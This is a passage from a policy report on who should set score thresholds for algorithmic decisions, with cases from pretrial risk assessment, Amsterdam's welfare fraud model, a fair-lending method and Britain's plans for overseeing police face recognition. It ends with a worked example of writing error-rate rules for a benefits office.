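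Pretrial courts set their thresholds locally. The Public Safety Assessment gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing court. Each place that uses it has its own matrix, a grid that turns the two scores into a recommendation such as release without conditions or close supervision. Committees of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and court staff typically fill in the grid, so two defendants with the same scores can get different recommendations in neighbouring counties. Committees can respond quickly to complaints. Within months of introducing its matrix in 2017, New Jersey made the recommendations stricter for people charged with certain gun offences after police and others complained. Defendants had the most to lose from that change, but they rarely had seats on the committees and relied on defence lawyers to speak for them.

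Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, but officials overruled them. The city had tried unusually hard to make the model fair. Its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project, objecting to treating applicants as suspects. The city ran a pilot in 2023 anyway. Developers had reduced an earlier bias against applicants with a migration background, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Officials dropped the model because of these results, not because of the council's opposition. The council had also questioned whether the city should score applicants at all, which a more accurate model would not have settled.

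### Combining different people's preferences

A panel that agrees on the facts may still disagree about the threshold. Suppose five members of the benefits office's panel prefer 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.33, but a member can pull it toward their own preference by exaggerating. If the last member claims to want 1.0, the average rises to 0.37, while the median stays at 0.3. If each member is less satisfied the further the threshold moves from their own choice, the median also wins a majority vote against any other value.

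But the median ignores how much each person has at stake. If seasonal workers suffer all the wrongly held payments and have one seat in five, the other members can outvote them every time. Surveys that measure how people weigh the two errors have the same weakness if everyone's answer counts equally.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the parties which outcomes are possible before they debate fairness. The method calculates how well the decision-maker and the affected groups would do under many different policies. It then discards any policy that another one beats on both fairness and the decision-maker's interests. Gupta and colleagues leave the choice among the remaining policies to the parties, because it depends on their values.

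Their lending example, based on German credit data, shows why the order matters. If fairness means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, a lender that sets separate thresholds for each group can achieve it and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. If fairness means eliminating the gap between groups, the lender keeps less than 75%. A committee that wrote "equal outcomes" into a rule before seeing these figures might regret it. Under the second definition, the lender could do better by deciding some cases partly at random, but an applicant who lost the draw might find this hard to accept.

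The method requires an estimate of how much a refusal harms an applicant, and the harm may differ between groups. If the lender supplies that estimate, a process meant to include borrowers will reflect the lender's guess of how much refusals harm them. Separate thresholds for different groups may also be illegal in some fields.

### Britain's plan for face recognition

The British government could decide who sets the match threshold for police face searches, which police chiefs now set themselves. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed a new oversight body that would, after consultation, set the rules against bias, possibly in a statutory code approved by Parliament.

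The plan announced on 4 November 2026 seems to give the body less power over the rules. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new watchdog will advise on standards, while the government will consult it when developing the code for police. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. All police systems will need independent tests for bias.

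The announcement does not say who will set match thresholds, and none of the consultation's 17 questions asked about this. A Home Office survey of 3,920 adults found that 91% would accept retrospective searches for murder suspects and 61% would accept them for antisocial behaviour. This suggests people might accept more false matches for serious crimes, but the results printed in the consultation don't show how many they would tolerate for either type of offence.

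William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge and who would judge whether each use was effective and acceptable. He also asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which only in the code. This matters for thresholds because a government can usually change a code more easily than a statute.

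Police may choose their next threshold before any of this is settled. The government has not yet presented the Police Reform Bill to Parliament, and the Home Office says forces can start adopting the new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027.

The consultation received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the Home Office did not treat them as representative of the public. In one response that dealt directly with thresholds, *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues want statutory codes to cover who may change a match threshold, which error rates police must monitor, and what values should guide the choice. The regulator would review later changes, and a standing committee of trained community members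 would advise it throughout.

Oswald and colleagues also argue that liberal countries set match thresholds conservatively, to avoid false positives. The principle is good, but it doesn't describe Britain well, since police chiefs there abandoned a stricter threshold after a month. They would put live recognition in the highest risk category, which would require approval in advance, and retrospective searches in the middle one, where a force would follow the code, register its test results and notify the regulator. This ranking makes sense if the main concern is scanning crowds, but the available figures suggest that retrospective searches need at least as much scrutiny as live recognition if the concern is false matches.

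### Fixing the tolerated errors and letting technicians set the number

A middle course is to make the value judgments in a public rule and let technicians set the number. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends a similar division for face recognition, with general rules in a statute and details in secondary legislation that the government can change faster. For thresholds, the public rule would state which errors are tolerable and when the agency must review them. Technicians would then find the cutoff that complies, and adjust it when the model or the population changes.

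Some institutions already recalculate cutoffs without reopening the decisions behind them. The kidney policy reserves the best 20% of kidneys for certain patients, and every year analysts recalculate which kidneys belong in that 20% without holding a public meeting. When a new version of a test is harder than the last, an examination board's statisticians might lower the pass mark from 65 to 63 to keep the standard the same, without calling a new panel.

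The hard part is writing the rule. Suppose a rule requires the benefits office to catch at least 60% of frauds and hold no more than 5% of honest claims. When the office adopts the rule, a threshold of 0.4 meets both limits. The table shows how that threshold performs after two changes from earlier in this report: a fall in fraud to 2%, and a new trick that lets frauds get very low scores.

| Situation | Frauds caught | Honest claims held | Precision | Result under the rule |
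|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 4.4% | 60% | Complies |
| Fraud falls to 2% | 60% | 4.4% | 22% | Complies |
| A new trick spreads | 46% | 4.6% | 60% | Breaks the rule |

When fraud falls, technicians have no reason under the rule to act, even though most of the people whose payments they hold are now honest. They can't comply with the rule once the new trick spreads. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch 62% of frauds but hold 25% of honest claims. The office would have to reopen the rule or improve the model, and it would be right to do so in public, because the option it chose before is no longer available.

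A rule that fixed the exchange rate at 1.5 would handle the fall in fraud better. Technicians would raise the cutoff and hold about a quarter as many honest claims. But they would catch only 40% of the frauds, which would break a rule that also required them to catch 60%. The rule therefore works better if the exchange rate determines the threshold and the error rates only trigger a review.

A limit can also be too loose to affect the choice of threshold, like Immigration Enforcement's ceiling on false alerts at Holyhead. A public body that wants its rule to affect that choice should check which thresholds the rule would forbid before adopting it.

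For the rule to work, someone must also measure the errors, including the misses. U.S. Bank's experience suggests that this should not be left to the managers who would have to pay for improvements. Police officers and others interviewed by Oswald and colleagues suggested that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to rely on the supplier's assurances. A national regulator could spread the cost by testing a system once for all 43 forces in England and Wales, although each force would still have to check its own pictures and searches.

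The effort of public rulemaking is hard to justify for a filter that delays a card payment by a minute. It is easier to justify when a public body stops someone's income, detains them or puts them under suspicion, and they cannot go elsewhere. In those cases, the public rule should also define what counts as an error. Otherwise, technicians could meet a limit on wrongly held claims by counting claimants who misunderstood the form as fraudulent, without changing the threshold or releasing any payments.
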